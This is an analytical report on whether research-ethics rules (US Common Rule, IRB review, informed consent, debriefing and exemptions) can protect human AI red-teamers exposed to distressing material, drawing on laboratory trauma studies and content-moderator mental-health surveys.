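# Consent and debriefing for AI red-teamers: can research ethics govern opt-in exposure to distressing material?

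## What research ethics requires and what AI red-teamers do

AI red-teaming means deliberately trying to make an AI system produce harmful outputs so that the developer can fix the fault before ordinary users encounter it. Red-teamers may be employees, contractors, volunteers or crowdworkers (people paid per task or session through an online platform, usually without an employment contract). The work exposes them to distressing material (text, images, audio or video about subjects such as violence, abuse, hate or self-harm), and many encounter it session after session.

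Psychologists who expose participants to distressing material must tell them what is coming, get their agreement, let them stop, and debrief them afterwards. Some red-teaming projects now adopt one of these requirements by making exposure opt-in, so that only people who have agreed beforehand receive the distressing material. For example, Mercor, which supplies AI developers with contract workers, advertises a red-teaming job in which "higher-sensitivity projects" are optional and come with guidelines and wellness resources.

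In a psychology laboratory, though, signing the consent form is one of several steps. Before a participant signs, a committee has made the investigator reduce the risk, and the participant can still leave after signing. An opt-in copied from research without those other steps may protect nobody, so it matters which of them still work when the exposure is part of someone's job.

### The rules for research on people

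In the United States, the main rules are in a federal regulation, 45 CFR 46, known as the Common Rule. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) is one of the agencies that apply it and provides the text in *Protection of Human Subjects* (2021). The rule covers research that a federal agency conducts, supports or otherwise regulates. It defines research as a systematic investigation "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge". A human subject is a living person about whom an investigator obtains information by intervening or interacting with them, or by using private information or biological samples that identify them. Whether red-teamers fit these definitions is a separate legal question, but a company can adopt the procedures voluntarily.

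An institutional review board (IRB), which other countries call a research ethics committee, must approve a study before it starts, so the researchers never make the final decision on whether its risk is acceptable. The board has at least five members. One must have mainly non-scientific concerns, one must have no other tie to the institution, and members may not help review projects in which they have a conflict of interest. The board can approve a study, demand changes or refuse it, and can later suspend it if it leads to unexpected serious harm. University officials may block a study that the board has approved, but they may not approve one that it has not.

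Before approving a study, and before anyone asks participants for consent, the members must find that the investigator has minimised the risks, that the remaining risks are reasonable given the expected benefits and the importance of the knowledge sought, and that the selection of subjects is fair.

How closely the board reviews a study depends on whether its risk is more than minimal. HHS defines minimal risk as harm or discomfort whose probability and size are "not greater in and of themselves than those ordinarily encountered in daily life" or in routine physical or psychological examinations and tests. The chairperson or one experienced reviewer can alone approve certain listed kinds of study if they pose no more than minimal risk. A study that poses more goes to a meeting with a majority of the members present, and the board normally reviews it again at least once a year. The investigator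 ordinarily cannot skip informed consent for such a study.

Informed consent is agreement that a person gives freely, knowing and understanding what they are agreeing to. The investigator must supply the information that a reasonable person would want, starting with a short account of the main reasons for and against taking part. This information also includes the expected duration, the foreseeable risks and discomforts, and whom to contact. If the study poses more than minimal risk, the investigator must say whether compensation or treatment is available for injury, even if neither is. The investigator may not use the form to ask participants to give up legal rights, and must seek consent in circumstances that limit the chance of coercion or undue influence. Undue influence is an offer or pressure that leads someone to accept a risk against their better judgement.

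Investigators must tell participants that they have the right to withdraw at any time "without penalty or loss of benefits" to which they are otherwise entitled. This protects what a participant is already owed, but it does not settle whether someone who leaves ten minutes into an hour-long study gets the whole fee. Universities set their own rules on that.

In research debriefing, researchers talk or write to participants after a study to explain its purpose, check for distress and direct them to help. This differs from psychological debriefing, a clinical session in which people recount a recent trauma. The Common Rule contains no general duty to debrief. Its closest provision is a condition for waiving or altering consent, under which subjects should, whenever appropriate, receive further relevant information afterwards.

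Psychologists' duty to debrief comes from their profession. The American Psychological Association (APA) adopted its current code in 2002 and amended it in 2010 and 2016 (*Ethical Principles of Psychologists and Code of Conduct*, 2017). The code's research standards, reproduced in Defiance College's *Institutional Review Board Materials*, require psychologists to promptly offer participants information about the study's nature, results and conclusions, and to take reasonable steps to correct any misconceptions the psychologists know of. If they become aware that the procedures have harmed a participant, they must take reasonable steps to minimise the harm, but the debriefing standard does not require them to check for it.

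Another standard in the code forbids deceiving people about research that is reasonably expected to cause severe emotional distress. Researchers who show participants upsetting pictures therefore cannot wait until the debriefing to tell them what sort of study they joined. These standards may change. APA's *Ethics Committee Presents* lists a session at the August 2026 convention on a draft revision of the code.

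### One procedure from start to finish

The International Affective Picture System is a set of pleasant, neutral and unpleasant images that researchers use to produce emotions in the laboratory. The University of Massachusetts (UMass) publishes guidance for its researchers who want to use the set, showing how the general rules translate into specific actions.

A researcher who plans to show unpleasant images must submit the study to the full board, whereas studies with only pleasant or neutral images do not automatically need full-board review. The application must explain why the unpleasant images are essential and what insight they should bring. It must also list every risk, describe how the researcher will reduce it, and state the percentage of each kind of picture, for example 25% pleasant, 50% neutral and 25% unpleasant. The board therefore knows the share of unpleasant images before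 the study begins and can ask the researcher to reduce it.

The consent form then describes the pictures. The suggested wording for the unpleasant ones mentions sexually explicit and violent images that may be hard to look at. It also states that anyone who feels too uncomfortable may leave at once "without giving up credit or payment". The form gives contact details for the principal investigator and for psychological services. Afterwards, the researcher must debrief every participant.

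The researcher must also prepare an information sheet for any laboratory staff who might see the images, describing the images and including representative samples, and must tell the board how the research team will verify that staff have understood. A research assistant resembles a red-teamer more than a participant does, in that the assistant is paid a wage and may see the same images at work with one participant after another. Yet the guidance gives assistants less protection than participants. They receive information and a check of understanding, but no promise that they can leave on full pay and no compulsory debriefing. Anyone who wants to apply research ethics to red-teaming has to decide whether to treat red-teamers as participants or as research staff.

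### Who does red-teaming, and what a session consists of

In *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge*, Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues (2024) trace the term "red-teaming" to the US military, which assigned some of its own people to play the enemy in war games. Computer security firms adopted the term for staged break-ins, and AI companies took it from them. The paper describes a mixed workforce. Large companies have in-house teams, whose members have secure jobs but may not be in a position to refuse a request. Companies also invite outside experts, as OpenAI did with more than 50 before it released GPT-4 in March 2023. These experts sometimes receive credits, contacts or prestige instead of money. Other companies buy the work from vendors, often overseas. Volunteers also take part in public events. At the best-known event, held at the DEF CON hacking conference in 2023, over 2,000 volunteers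 attacked the largest language models, and the organisers made room for novices and even children.

Experience varies just as widely. Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people in China who did red-teaming or worked closely with it, at technology companies, independent testing firms and universities. They were between 20 and 35 years old, and more than half had been doing the work for under a year. Mercor's *AI Safety Red Teamer* advertisement, by contrast, is for people with five years' experience, at $70 to $84 an hour. They work as independent contractors on projects that may end early.

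Published exercises tend to be short. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 38 exercises with human testers and 190 automated methods. Engagements lasted from thirty minutes to two weeks. Advertised jobs can take much more time. Trajectory Labs' advertisement, *AI Red Teamer*, is for a contractor to work at least 30 hours a week.

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) gives the fullest account of an ordinary session. It describes a project at the AI company Anthropic with 324 US crowdworkers. Each worker read the instructions and a warning, chose a topic, and wrote a short description of the plan. The worker then had a conversation with the model, usually of one to four turns, and at each turn picked the more harmful of two possible replies. At the end, the worker rated how successful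 the attempt had been, from 0 to 4. Five such conversations made up a task, and workers could finish at least two tasks an hour.

About 50 workers produced some 80% of the 38,961 conversations, or roughly 620 each, while most others produced few.

A commercial project can involve harsher material. *Meta posed as teens to test rival AI chatbots* (Constantin, 2026) reports on a WIRED investigation into a Meta project in which hundreds of contractors pretended to be teenagers to see how ChatGPT, Gemini and Character.AI would handle suicide, drugs and sex. According to a Chinese account of the same investigation, 爱范儿's *ChatGPT这些翻车回答，居然是Meta找外包干的* (2026), Meta ran the work through a Dublin contractor, Covalen. Workers sent the chatbots text prompts and pictures, some showing pills, knives and nooses, and copied the replies into spreadsheets. One worker said the job had shown them many things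 they would rather not have seen.

### How it differs from content moderation

Red-teamers handle much the same categories of material as content moderators, who review what users have posted on a platform and decide whether it stays up. But a moderator mainly looks at what others have made. A red-teamer has to take on a character, perhaps a harasser or a trafficker, work out what that person would try, carry it out in writing, and then judge the result. Gillespie and colleagues add that a tester may first have to study a hate group in order to imitate it. The character may also be someone with no malicious intent, such as a person with a history of eating disorders who asks for diet advice.

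Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025), in *When Testing AI Tests Us*, call red-teaming "interactional labor" because the tester and the model create the distressing material together. *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026), a study that recruited testers from stereotyped groups, also distinguishes simulating harmful content from observing it, and adds that psychological research on red-teamers is scarce.

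Unlike participants in a picture study, who aren't rewarded for finding worse pictures, red-teamers succeed by getting worse replies. A skilled and conscientious tester will therefore tend to see more distressing material than a poor one.

Red-teaming is not necessarily harder than content moderation. A tester who is free to choose the topic can avoid whatever they find unbearable, which a moderator working through a queue usually cannot. Ganguli and colleagues' project involved both kinds of work, with a second group of workers reading and rating transcripts of the attacks. They considered the reading potentially riskier and gave it to a smaller group with whom they had closer contact. However, their testers could choose topics because the researchers designed the task that way, and a client who wants 500 conversations about self-harm will not offer that choice.

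### What the research procedures take for granted

The UMass procedure works well partly because it was written for brief studies in which one investigator runs the study, takes responsibility for it, and chooses the pictures in advance. The participants, often students who get course credit or a small fee, also don't depend on the payment for their living.

Paid red-teaming can break every one of these conditions. Crowdwork involves a task designer, who writes and posts the task, a platform and a worker, but no single investigator. In *Worker Discretion Advised*, Qian, Suh and colleagues (2025) held separate design sessions with 15 task designers, 11 crowdworkers and 3 platform representatives about how to warn workers of risky content, and found gaps in who was responsible for what. A consent form in the UMass style would give a distressed worker a name and a number to contact, but in a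 chain such as Meta, Covalen and the contractor, it is not obvious whose name that would be.

The second condition fails when a contract runs for months or a worker goes straight from one project to the next. As for the third, nobody can state the percentage of unpleasant replies beforehand, because the exercise is meant to find out what the model will produce. A task designer can fix the topics, cap the number of conversations and estimate the rest from a pilot, but that estimate is less certain than the picture researcher's list of images.

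The fourth condition is the hardest to judge. AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by a union and an advocacy group on US data workers in general, describes people who struggle to make ends meet and have no mental health protections. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes a more varied AI-training workforce that includes professionals facing layoffs, underemployed writers, and people with full-time jobs who do the work on the side. Workers with another salary can use the right to stop much more easily than those who need pay from the next session to cover their rent.

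Some research is closer to red-teaming than this contrast suggests. Psychologists also recruit from online platforms, so some research participants depend on the money too. The Common Rule also covers clinical trials, which can last for years. Its provisions for long studies include yearly review and, where appropriate, a promise to tell participants about new findings that might change their minds about continuing. A one-hour picture study hardly needs these provisions, but they may suit red-teaming better than the picture procedure does.

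### An invented project

To illustrate the difference in scale, suppose a company hires 40 crowdworkers to red-team a chatbot. Each works four one-hour sessions a week for 12 weeks, at $20 an hour, and has 25 conversations with the chatbot per session.

| | Per worker | Whole project |
|---|---|---|
| One-hour sessions | 48 | 1,920 |
| Conversations | 1,200 | 48,000 |
| Pay | $960 | $38,400 |

The size is realistic. Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic collected about 39,000 conversations and paid crowdworkers hired through the freelancing platform Upwork the same $20 an hour. The pace is brisk, at 25 conversations an hour, compared with at least ten for their workers. The work is also spread more evenly, with 1,200 conversations for each worker, about twice the average for the 50 busiest people in their project.

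A picture study that shows 100 images in the proportions of the UMass example exposes each participant to 25 unpleasant ones, once. That figure is not directly comparable to the 1,200 conversations, because many of them will produce nothing harmful. But even if only one conversation in ten produces a harmful reply, the worker sees 120 such replies over the 12 weeks, all to prompts the worker wrote. The work pays $80 a week, which is not enough to live on, though a worker may well earn a living from several such projects at once.

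## Deciding whether a red-teaming project is research on its own testers

US law requires an IRB to review a project like this only if the project meets three tests in the Common Rule. The rule must bind the institution, the activity must be research, and the investigator must obtain information about the people who take part. None of these tests depends on how distressing the material is.

### The three tests

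The first test depends on federal involvement, but *Citizen Scientists as Human Subjects*, an article on research by members of the public, reports that most US universities apply the rule to all their studies of people, whoever pays. According to the article, a study needs no IRB review if it takes place outside a university, without federal money, and has nothing to do with a product regulated by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) or the Environmental Protection Agency. Most commercial red-teaming meets these conditions. A company that red-teams on a federal research grant does not, and one that sells its chatbot as a medical device should check the FDA's rules.

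Whether an activity is research depends on whether the investigator designed it to contribute to generalizable knowledge. The definition that HHS applies includes "testing, and evaluation", so calling an exercise a test does not exclude it. Shmueli, Fell and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Fair Pay*, an analysis of crowdwork in language-processing research, point out that a study can be research even if it is never published. They also place industry studies outside the definition, but nothing in its wording depends on the setting. Industry studies usually escape review because the rule does not bind the company.

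The last test, that the information be "about" the tester, is the hardest to apply because it is unclear whether an attack prompt is information about the tester or about the chatbot. Hiring a tester through a platform and collecting their prompts would satisfy the contact requirement, since communication alone is enough.

Universities disagree about what counts as human subjects research. Kaushik, Lipton and London (2023), in *Resolving the Human Subjects Status of Machine Learning's Crowdworkers*, quote Whittier College, which tells its researchers that interviews about things, products or policies may not count. Loyola University, which they also quote, asks only whether the researchers will publish or present the data, and whether they interact with people or see private information about them. The University of Washington takes a middle position. It says, in guidance that Shmueli and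 colleagues quote, that asking people what they think about something, or how they do something, usually produces information about them. A red-teamer's prompts show how that person tries to break a chatbot, so Washington might well count the tester as a subject where Whittier would not.

### Three projects

| | Company tests its own product before release | University collects attack prompts for a dataset | University also studies testers' mood or demographics |
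|---|---|---|---|
| Does the rule bind the institution? | Usually not | Usually | Usually |
| Is the activity research? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Is the information about the testers? | No | Disputed | Yes |
| Is it human subjects research? | No | Disputed | Yes |

The company's answer stays the same however distressing the material is. Even if its testers spent 12 weeks eliciting descriptions of torture, the project would still be a product test that a private company funds to fix one chatbot.

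Kaushik and colleagues discuss a real example similar to the university's dataset, in which Xu and colleagues hired crowdworkers to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies, then used the conversations to train safer models. These workers may not be subjects, because the information they supplied was not about them in the relevant sense. But Xu's team also built a taxonomy of offensive language to classify what the workers had written, and suggested that others might use it in future research. Someone could use such a dataset to work out which workers were inclined to use, or good at using, particular kinds of abuse.

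In the third project, the researchers are clearly studying the testers. The project resembles an experiment that Kaushik and colleagues also give as an example. Crowdworkers each wrote seven truths and seven plausible lies, and the researchers examined how the deception related to gender and age.

The reason for measuring mood matters, though. In *The Protection of Non-Subjects from Research Harm* (2022), the federal Secretary's Advisory Committee on Human Research Protections (SACHRP) considered people whom research puts at risk although they are not its subjects. It advised that collecting information about them solely to assess their exposure to risk does not generally make them subjects. This advice is not binding, but under it a university can check its testers' mood to spot anyone in trouble without turning them into subjects. If the researchers later want to analyse the scores for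 a paper, they should go to the IRB first.

### Subjects or extra members of the team

Kaushik and colleagues argue that crowdworkers are sometimes research subjects and sometimes an extension of the research team. The workers in one experiment, which was close to red-teaming, are among their clearest examples of subjects. One group wrote questions about a passage for $0.15 each. Another group tried to write questions that a model would get wrong, and earned an extra $0.15 for each success. The workers were under study because the researchers compared the two groups to learn how the set-up changed what workers did.

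Most crowdwork is different. Kaushik and colleagues argue that a researcher and a crowdworker who do the same task must have the same status, so either both are subjects or both are staff. They choose staff for three reasons. First, a researcher who labels her own data does not seem to be experimenting on herself. Second, the information comes from her but is not about her, and it is used to build the tools of the research. Third, if everyone who supplied useful information were a subject, every member of every research team would be one, which Kaushik and colleagues consider absurd.

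The same reasoning applies to a researcher who writes attack prompts for her own dataset, and I would accept it as a reading of the rule.

It is much less useful for deciding who needs protection. The crowdworker and the researcher write the same hateful prompts and read the same replies, but the researcher has a salary and an employer. Kaushik and colleagues want labour and workplace safety law to protect workers who are not research subjects. But according to the *Ethics Whitepaper* (2024), a guide to research on large language models, crowdworkers often lack basic workplace rights and any way to seek redress.

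SACHRP recommends that IRBs stay aware of risks to research staff and consider involving whoever manages those risks at the institution, such as the occupational safety office. This helps only partly, because the advice is for boards already reviewing a study with human subjects. If red-teamers are the only people involved and they count as staff, the board may never hear of the project.

Kaushik and colleagues cite Shmueli and colleagues for the opposing view, that all such crowdwork is human subjects research, and the *Ethics Whitepaper* reads them in much the same way. But Shmueli and colleagues are more cautious. They call the status of crowdworkers a "gray area" in some cases, and warn that treating every crowdworker as a subject could have a "chilling effect" on universities while industry carried on as before.

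They say that a project needs an initial IRB review if it obtains workers' platform IDs. They regard an ID as identifiable private information because it leads back to an account with a name, an email address and bank details. They also rate writing tasks as the most likely to expose sensitive information about the worker, and red-teaming consists largely of writing. Research ethics still applies when workers are paid.

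The two papers therefore disagree more about when a person's writing is information about that person than about whether to judge case by case. Kaushik and colleagues think it depends on what the researchers intend to analyse. Shmueli and colleagues stress how much the text reveals regardless of that intent, along with details the platform records automatically, such as the time a worker took. The wording of the rule supports Kaushik and colleagues, but a research team's plans can change once it has the data.

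Few researchers seem to have consulted an IRB. Shmueli and colleagues examined 6,776 papers from three leading language-processing conferences between 2015 and 2020 and found 703 that used crowdworkers. Of these, 122 mentioned payment and only 14 (2%) mentioned IRB review or exemption. Some of the others may have had a review and not reported it, and the count ends just as the conferences were beginning to encourage sections on ethics.

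### Splitting a study in two

Kaushik and colleagues also found a loophole. The rule covers an investigator who obtains information from people by interacting with them and then "uses, studies, or analyzes" it. Suppose one team collects data from crowdworkers, removes the names and releases it without studying the workers. A second team downloads the data and uses it to study the workers, but never interacts with them and cannot identify them. IRB review might not be required for either team, although a single team that did both jobs would need it.

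Researchers have used datasets of harmless text to study the workers who wrote it. Several teams released language datasets with anonymised worker identifiers. Geva and colleagues later used these datasets to show that models trained on some workers' writing did worse on other workers' writing. They also trained models to predict which worker had written a text.

Company data can reach universities by a similar route. *The Upworthy Research Archive* contains 32,487 experiments by the media company Upworthy, which did not need committee review to test its headlines. Cornell University's IRB decided that US research ethics regulations did not govern the archive project, because the data described no individuals and Upworthy had run the experiments alone, years earlier. Headline tests upset hardly anyone, but in red-teaming the distress comes while testers are producing the data, so a review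 of the later analysis would be too late to prevent it.

To close the loophole, Kaushik and colleagues propose adding the word "releases" to the rule. A team would then need approval before collecting any dataset that it plans to publish and that others could use to study the workers. They also suggest that IRBs judge a whole portfolio of related studies together, because a team could still split its study into two applications and keep the data to itself. Researchers would then have to predict their questions, which is difficult in a field where questions often come after the data. Neither change would affect a company that the rule does not bind.

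### What "exempt" means

"Exempt" and "not human subjects research" are different findings, though people often say "exempt" when they mean that the rule does not apply. A project that is not human subjects research falls outside the rule. Exempt research does have human subjects, but it fits one of eight categories in the rule that excuse the investigator from most of the requirements, including the usual consent provisions, as long as the study meets the conditions of its category.

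The confusion can make an IRB's answer hard to interpret. *What Ingredients Make for an Effective Crowdsourcing Protocol* (2021) reports that New York University's IRB considered building language datasets with crowdworkers "exempt from their oversight", even when the work included experiments on how to collect the data. Kaushik and colleagues consider such experiments the clearest cases of human subjects research, and the researchers in the 2021 study also collected worker IDs. The board may have used "exempt" to mean that the workers were not subjects, or that they were subjects in a low-risk category.

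Sources disagree about who may declare a study exempt. Kaushik and colleagues and Shmueli and colleagues both say that researchers cannot do it themselves, but HHS's research-protection office explains in *Exempt Research Determination* that the regulations do not require anyone other than the investigator to take part in the decision. The office recommends against leaving investigators to decide alone, because of the conflict of interest. Its guidance cites an older numbering of the rule, but the 2021 text does not name a decision-maker either, except where an exemption depends on a limited IRB review. Universities can be stricter. Ohio State University's *Exempt Research* page reserves the decision for designated staff and IRB members, and rules out exemption if participants might suffer more discomfort than they would in daily life.

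### Whether distressing material can be "benign"

The category closest to red-teaming covers "benign behavioral interventions". A study qualifies only if it meets every part of the definition. SACHRP reviewed the definition's wording in recommendations published by HHS (2017).

Some of the exemption's conditions are easy to meet. The subjects must be adults, which rules out children at a public red-teaming event. They must agree beforehand, as opt-in testers do. SACHRP says this agreement must be meaningful but need not amount to explicit consent, so an exempt study may tell people less than a full consent form would. The data must be spoken or written responses or audiovisual recordings, and typed prompts count as written responses.

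The investigator must also meet one of three privacy conditions. The first is that the data are recorded so that nobody can readily identify the subjects. The second is that disclosure would not reasonably put the subjects at legal risk or damage their finances, job prospects or reputation. Racist prompts with a tester's name attached would probably fail this condition. The third, for records that do identify people, is that an IRB does a limited review of the privacy protections.

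The requirement that the intervention be brief is harder to meet. SACHRP takes "brief" to mean between a few minutes and a few hours, all on a single day. If the intervention and the data collection are difficult to separate, the whole activity must be brief. This applies to red-teaming, because a tester's prompts are both intervention and data collection. A single one-hour session would be brief enough, but 48 sessions over 12 weeks would not. SACHRP applies this limit even when there is no danger. In one of its examples, two weeks of nightly background music in a nursing home is benign but too long.

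The intervention must also be harmless, painless, not physically invasive, and unlikely to have a significant lasting effect. SACHRP allows mild, passing discomfort such as boredom or the stress of a timed task. It would exempt a study that shows people magazine photographs of mildly sad or frightened faces, but not one in which a researcher posing as a date rejects students on a simulated dating app, because many students would feel humiliated.

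Finally, the investigator must have "no reason to think" that the subjects will find the intervention offensive or embarrassing. A task designer who writes a warning about hate speech, or makes the task opt-in because some people could not bear it, has such a reason. SACHRP lets the investigator consider who the subjects are, so using experienced testers might matter in borderline cases. An hour spent getting a chatbot to give bad tax advice could qualify, but material likely to upset the person who sees it could not, on any natural reading of these words.

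Failing the exemption does not stop a study, but an IRB then has to review it.

### What task designers say about review

For *Locating Risk* (2025), Qian, Shaw and colleagues interviewed 23 people who had designed crowdwork tasks with sensitive content. They recruited the designers through LinkedIn, publications and referrals, and paid each $30. Sixteen worked in industry and seven in universities, and all but one were in the United States. Nine had designed red-teaming tasks. Seventeen had dealt with hate speech and nine with violent or graphic content. In interviews of 60 to 90 minutes, each designer described a real task, from its purpose to what happened after workers had done it.

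All the academics said that their IRBs had deemed their research exempt. At UMass, a psychologist must go to the full board to show a volunteer a few unpleasant pictures. Some of the academics' tasks may have been mild, and some boards may have meant that the workers were not research subjects. But seven exemptions out of seven, in a sample that Qian and colleagues chose for its sensitive content, suggest that boards pay more attention to the kind of project than to what the worker sees. Qian and colleagues urge IRBs to think harder about recognising crowdworkers as subjects when the tasks are sensitive.

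The academics also described IRB approval as a hurdle at the start, with no oversight afterwards. This is partly because the rule does not normally require continuing review of studies that qualify for the quicker procedures. That is reasonable for a short survey that never changes, but red-teaming projects change all the time. When testers find a weakness, the designer wants more examples of it, so a project that was mild in its first week may not be mild in its sixth. Even so, Qian and colleagues thought the approval process had made the academics more mindful of risk.

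Some designers in industry had company guidelines on informing workers about risk, but one said there would be "no consequences" for ignoring them. Another reused a supervisor's template without changing it. Only one described a real check, a quality assurance department that reviewed every part of a task before it went live.

The study is small and relies on participants' accounts of their own conduct. Six of the seven academics were PhD students, and few participants came from large commercial annotation companies, where conditions may be better or worse. The study shows that a task designer can have an IRB's approval, or a company policy, without anyone checking on the workers, but it cannot show how often IRBs exempt distressing work.

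### What a company could adopt voluntarily

A company that the rule does not bind can still set up its own review. Some technology companies already have accredited IRBs, as Microsoft Research does, and others can hire an outside board or use a university partner's. These boards normally review only research, as Qian and colleagues note, so the company would have to extend their remit to product testing.

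It could then copy much of what makes a university's board useful. The board would see the plan before any tester did, and could insist on fewer conversations or a milder topic. HHS's rules for boards include other provisions worth copying. An IRB can observe the consent process and the research itself, or have someone else do so. If it refuses a study, it must give written reasons, and the investigator may reply. Boards that often review studies of economically disadvantaged people must consider including someone who knows that group well. For red-teaming, this could be a former red-teamer or content moderator.

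Some details would need to change. The hypothetical 12-week project would end long before its first yearly review, so a board could instead look at a sample of conversations after the first week and again whenever the client adds a topic.

Independence is much harder to copy. Investigators have a conflict of interest that can blind them to problems in their own studies, which is why *Citizen Scientists as Human Subjects* treats outside review as a basic principle. A university board isn't fully independent, since the university runs it, but the researcher who wants approval does not usually control it, and a university that ignores the rule risks its federal research funding. In a company, the management that wants the red-teaming results also pays the board, decides which projects to send to it, and can abolish it. An outside board would still have the company as a customer. Following the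 membership rules exactly would not solve this, because they require only one member from outside the institution.

A company can reduce the problem by giving most of the board's seats to outsiders, appointing them for fixed terms, and having the board report to someone other than the product team. If a vendor supplies the testers, the contract can require the board's approval before work begins, so that a client in a hurry cannot skip it. The company could also publish how many projects the board has refused or changed. Even with these measures, testers have no regulator to turn to if the company overrules its board, unless some other law provides one.

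## Estimating the harm that exposure does

Anyone who reviews a red-teaming project, whether on a university's IRB or a company's own board, has to estimate how much harm the exposure will do. Few researchers have studied red-teamers, so much of the evidence comes from laboratory volunteers, who see something upsetting once or twice, and content moderators, who see such material routinely at work. Most volunteers cope well, but many moderators do not. The reviewer has to decide which group a particular project resembles.

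Ethics boards once relied mostly on intuition to estimate harm. *Research is changing IRB views about PTSD studies* (2006) describes how the University of Oregon's board used to give a full review to all research on post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), a condition in which people relive a trauma, avoid reminders of it and stay on edge. After members saw what participants thought of such studies, they gave some a quicker review. They still sent a study to the full board if the researchers planned to do more than give participants a questionnaire.

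### Single exposures in the laboratory

Most studies of distress in trauma research ask people about traumas they have already lived through. *Is trauma research risky?*, a doctoral thesis (Stirling, 2024), reviews these studies. The largest source is a meta-analysis by Jaffe and colleagues (2015), which pools earlier studies of 73,959 people whom researchers had asked about experiences such as sexual or physical assault. Their distress averaged about 2.3 on a scale from 1 (minimal) to 5 (extreme), and they generally saw some benefit in taking part. Participants with PTSD symptoms averaged more than 3. In 87% of the studies, researchers measured distress only afterwards, so it is unclear how much of it participants had felt before taking part.

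Some individual studies are less reassuring. In a South African study that Stirling cites, 31% of 323 students reported marked distress after answering questions about child abuse. In another, about 44% of participants felt moderate to strong distress while they described their trauma and researchers recorded their heart rate, though the distress eased after that part of the study.

In one of the few experiments, Yeater and colleagues (2012) randomly assigned 504 undergraduates either to answer more than 300 questions about trauma and sex or to take ordinary cognitive tests. According to Stirling, nine of the students who answered the questions (3.4%) and five of those who took the tests (2.1%) scored above the midpoint on a scale of negative reactions. The highest score was about 5.5 out of 7. The students also rated everyday troubles, such as having a cavity drilled, as worse than answering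 the questions.

Answering questions about an old trauma is quite different from reading a new description of torture. Carter-Visscher, Naugle and colleagues (2007), in *Ethics of asking trauma-related questions and exposing participants to arousal-inducing stimuli*, came closer to red-teaming. They asked participants about childhood victimisation, exposed them to unpleasant sounds and images, and measured their reactions then and a week later. Participants generally reported low distress and said they would take part again. Those with a history of childhood trauma and PTSD symptoms found the questions more distressing than others did, but their distress was mild and soon passed. Stirling adds that the questions upset participants with a history of maltreatment more than the sounds and images did.

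Other researchers deliberately cause symptoms. In the trauma film method, healthy volunteers watch a film of something like a rape or the aftermath of a car crash, then keep a diary of each time part of it comes back to them involuntarily. Most people have at least one of these intrusive memories, and *Mental Imagery and Post-Traumatic Stress Disorder* reports an average of five or six in the following week, from 16 studies with 458 participants. According to *Experimental trauma rapidly modifies functional connectivity*, the symptoms last for hours or days and decline within a week, whereas those of PTSD persist. *Efficacy of stimulus discrimination training for reducing unwanted memories in student journalists* used 22 minutes of violent film, chosen because it produced intrusive memories for three to seven days.

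Stirling and two colleagues tested whether such a film poses more than minimal risk. One group watched an eight-minute rape scene from *The Accused*, another watched a skater's Olympic gold-medal performance, and a third did memory tests. Of the 45 people who finished the rape scene, 17 rated their negative emotions above the midpoint of a scale from −3 to 3, but none scored higher than 1.28. On a separate scale of negative mood, their average rose from 1.3 to 2.3, compared with a rise from 1.3 to 2.4 among people who did the memory tests. Stirling concludes that the film causes discomfort, which is less serious than harm, and poses no more than minimal risk.

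This conclusion goes further than the data allow. The Common Rule compares a study's risks with those of daily life, but the "everyday" stressors that participants compared with the film included the death of a close relative and arrest for a crime they had not committed. On average, participants rated the film as somewhat less bad than the listed events, though worse than at least one of them. The pattern was similar when the researchers separated common events from rare ones, which strengthens the result. However, participants gave these ratings in the same session as the film, so the figures leave out any memories that came back over the following week. UMass is more cautious and sends even studies that use still pictures of this kind to the full board.

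The sample also leaves out some people likely to react worst. On the consent form, the researchers asked victims of sexual or physical violence not to take part. Three of the 48 people who started the rape scene withdrew during it, and the results exclude their reactions.

### Repeated exposure at work

The main US psychiatric manual counts repeated or extreme work-related exposure to the details of traumatic events, including through pictures and video, as a possible cause of PTSD. Content moderators are an obvious group to study, but *Measuring the Mental Health of Content Reviewers, a Systematic Review* (2025) reports that only a few recent studies have tried to measure or improve their well-being, with little agreement on what to measure.

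*Content moderator mental health, secondary trauma and wellbeing* (Spence and colleagues, 2024) reports an anonymous online survey advertised through professional networks and social media. *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles* (Spence and DeMarco, 2025) reports a repeat of the survey at an international company that moderates content for the entertainment industry, where about 80% of the moderators answered. Both surveys used the CORE-10, ten questions about anxiety, depression, trauma and daily functioning over the past week.

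In *I've Seen Enough*, Gauthier, Ali and colleagues (2025) used separate questionnaires for disorders such as PTSD and depression. They recruited moderators through contractors in India, Colombia, Mexico and the Philippines, and accepted only people who had spent at least six hours a week on potentially distressing content for three months or more. They also studied a smaller group in the United States.

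| | Online survey (2024) | One company (2025) | Contractors abroad and US group (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample | 188 moderators | 160 moderators | 166 moderators abroad; 45 people in the US, including a comparison group |
| Average time in the job | 52 months | 21 months | At least 3 months |
| In the healthy range | 6.9% | 24.4% | Not applicable |
| Moderate to severe distress | 34.6% | 24.4% | Not applicable |
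| Score suggesting depression | 47.6% | 33.8% | 42–49% |
| Score suggesting PTSD | Not measured | Not measured | About 26% |

These percentages are high. Spence and DeMarco cite a study of students in which 17.2% had moderate to severe distress on the same scale. Gauthier and colleagues cite a 4% rate of PTSD among people who experience a potentially traumatic event. But all the percentages in the table come from questionnaires, and a score above a cut-off is not a diagnosis.

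In the 2024 survey, 34.6% of moderators had moderate to severe distress. Pendse and colleagues give this figure as 93.1%, but that counts everyone outside the healthy range, most of whom had low or mild distress.

The US study by Gauthier and colleagues has the best measurements and the smallest sample. Trained interviewers assessed 45 people, who were either moderators or data labellers and technical support staff who did not expect to see much graphic material. The moderators had PTSD symptoms that were 1.5 standard deviations more severe, a very large difference, and were about eight times as likely to have a current mood disorder. They were also about twice as likely to have ever had major depression. Some of those episodes may have come before the job, in which case part of the difference reflects who becomes a moderator.

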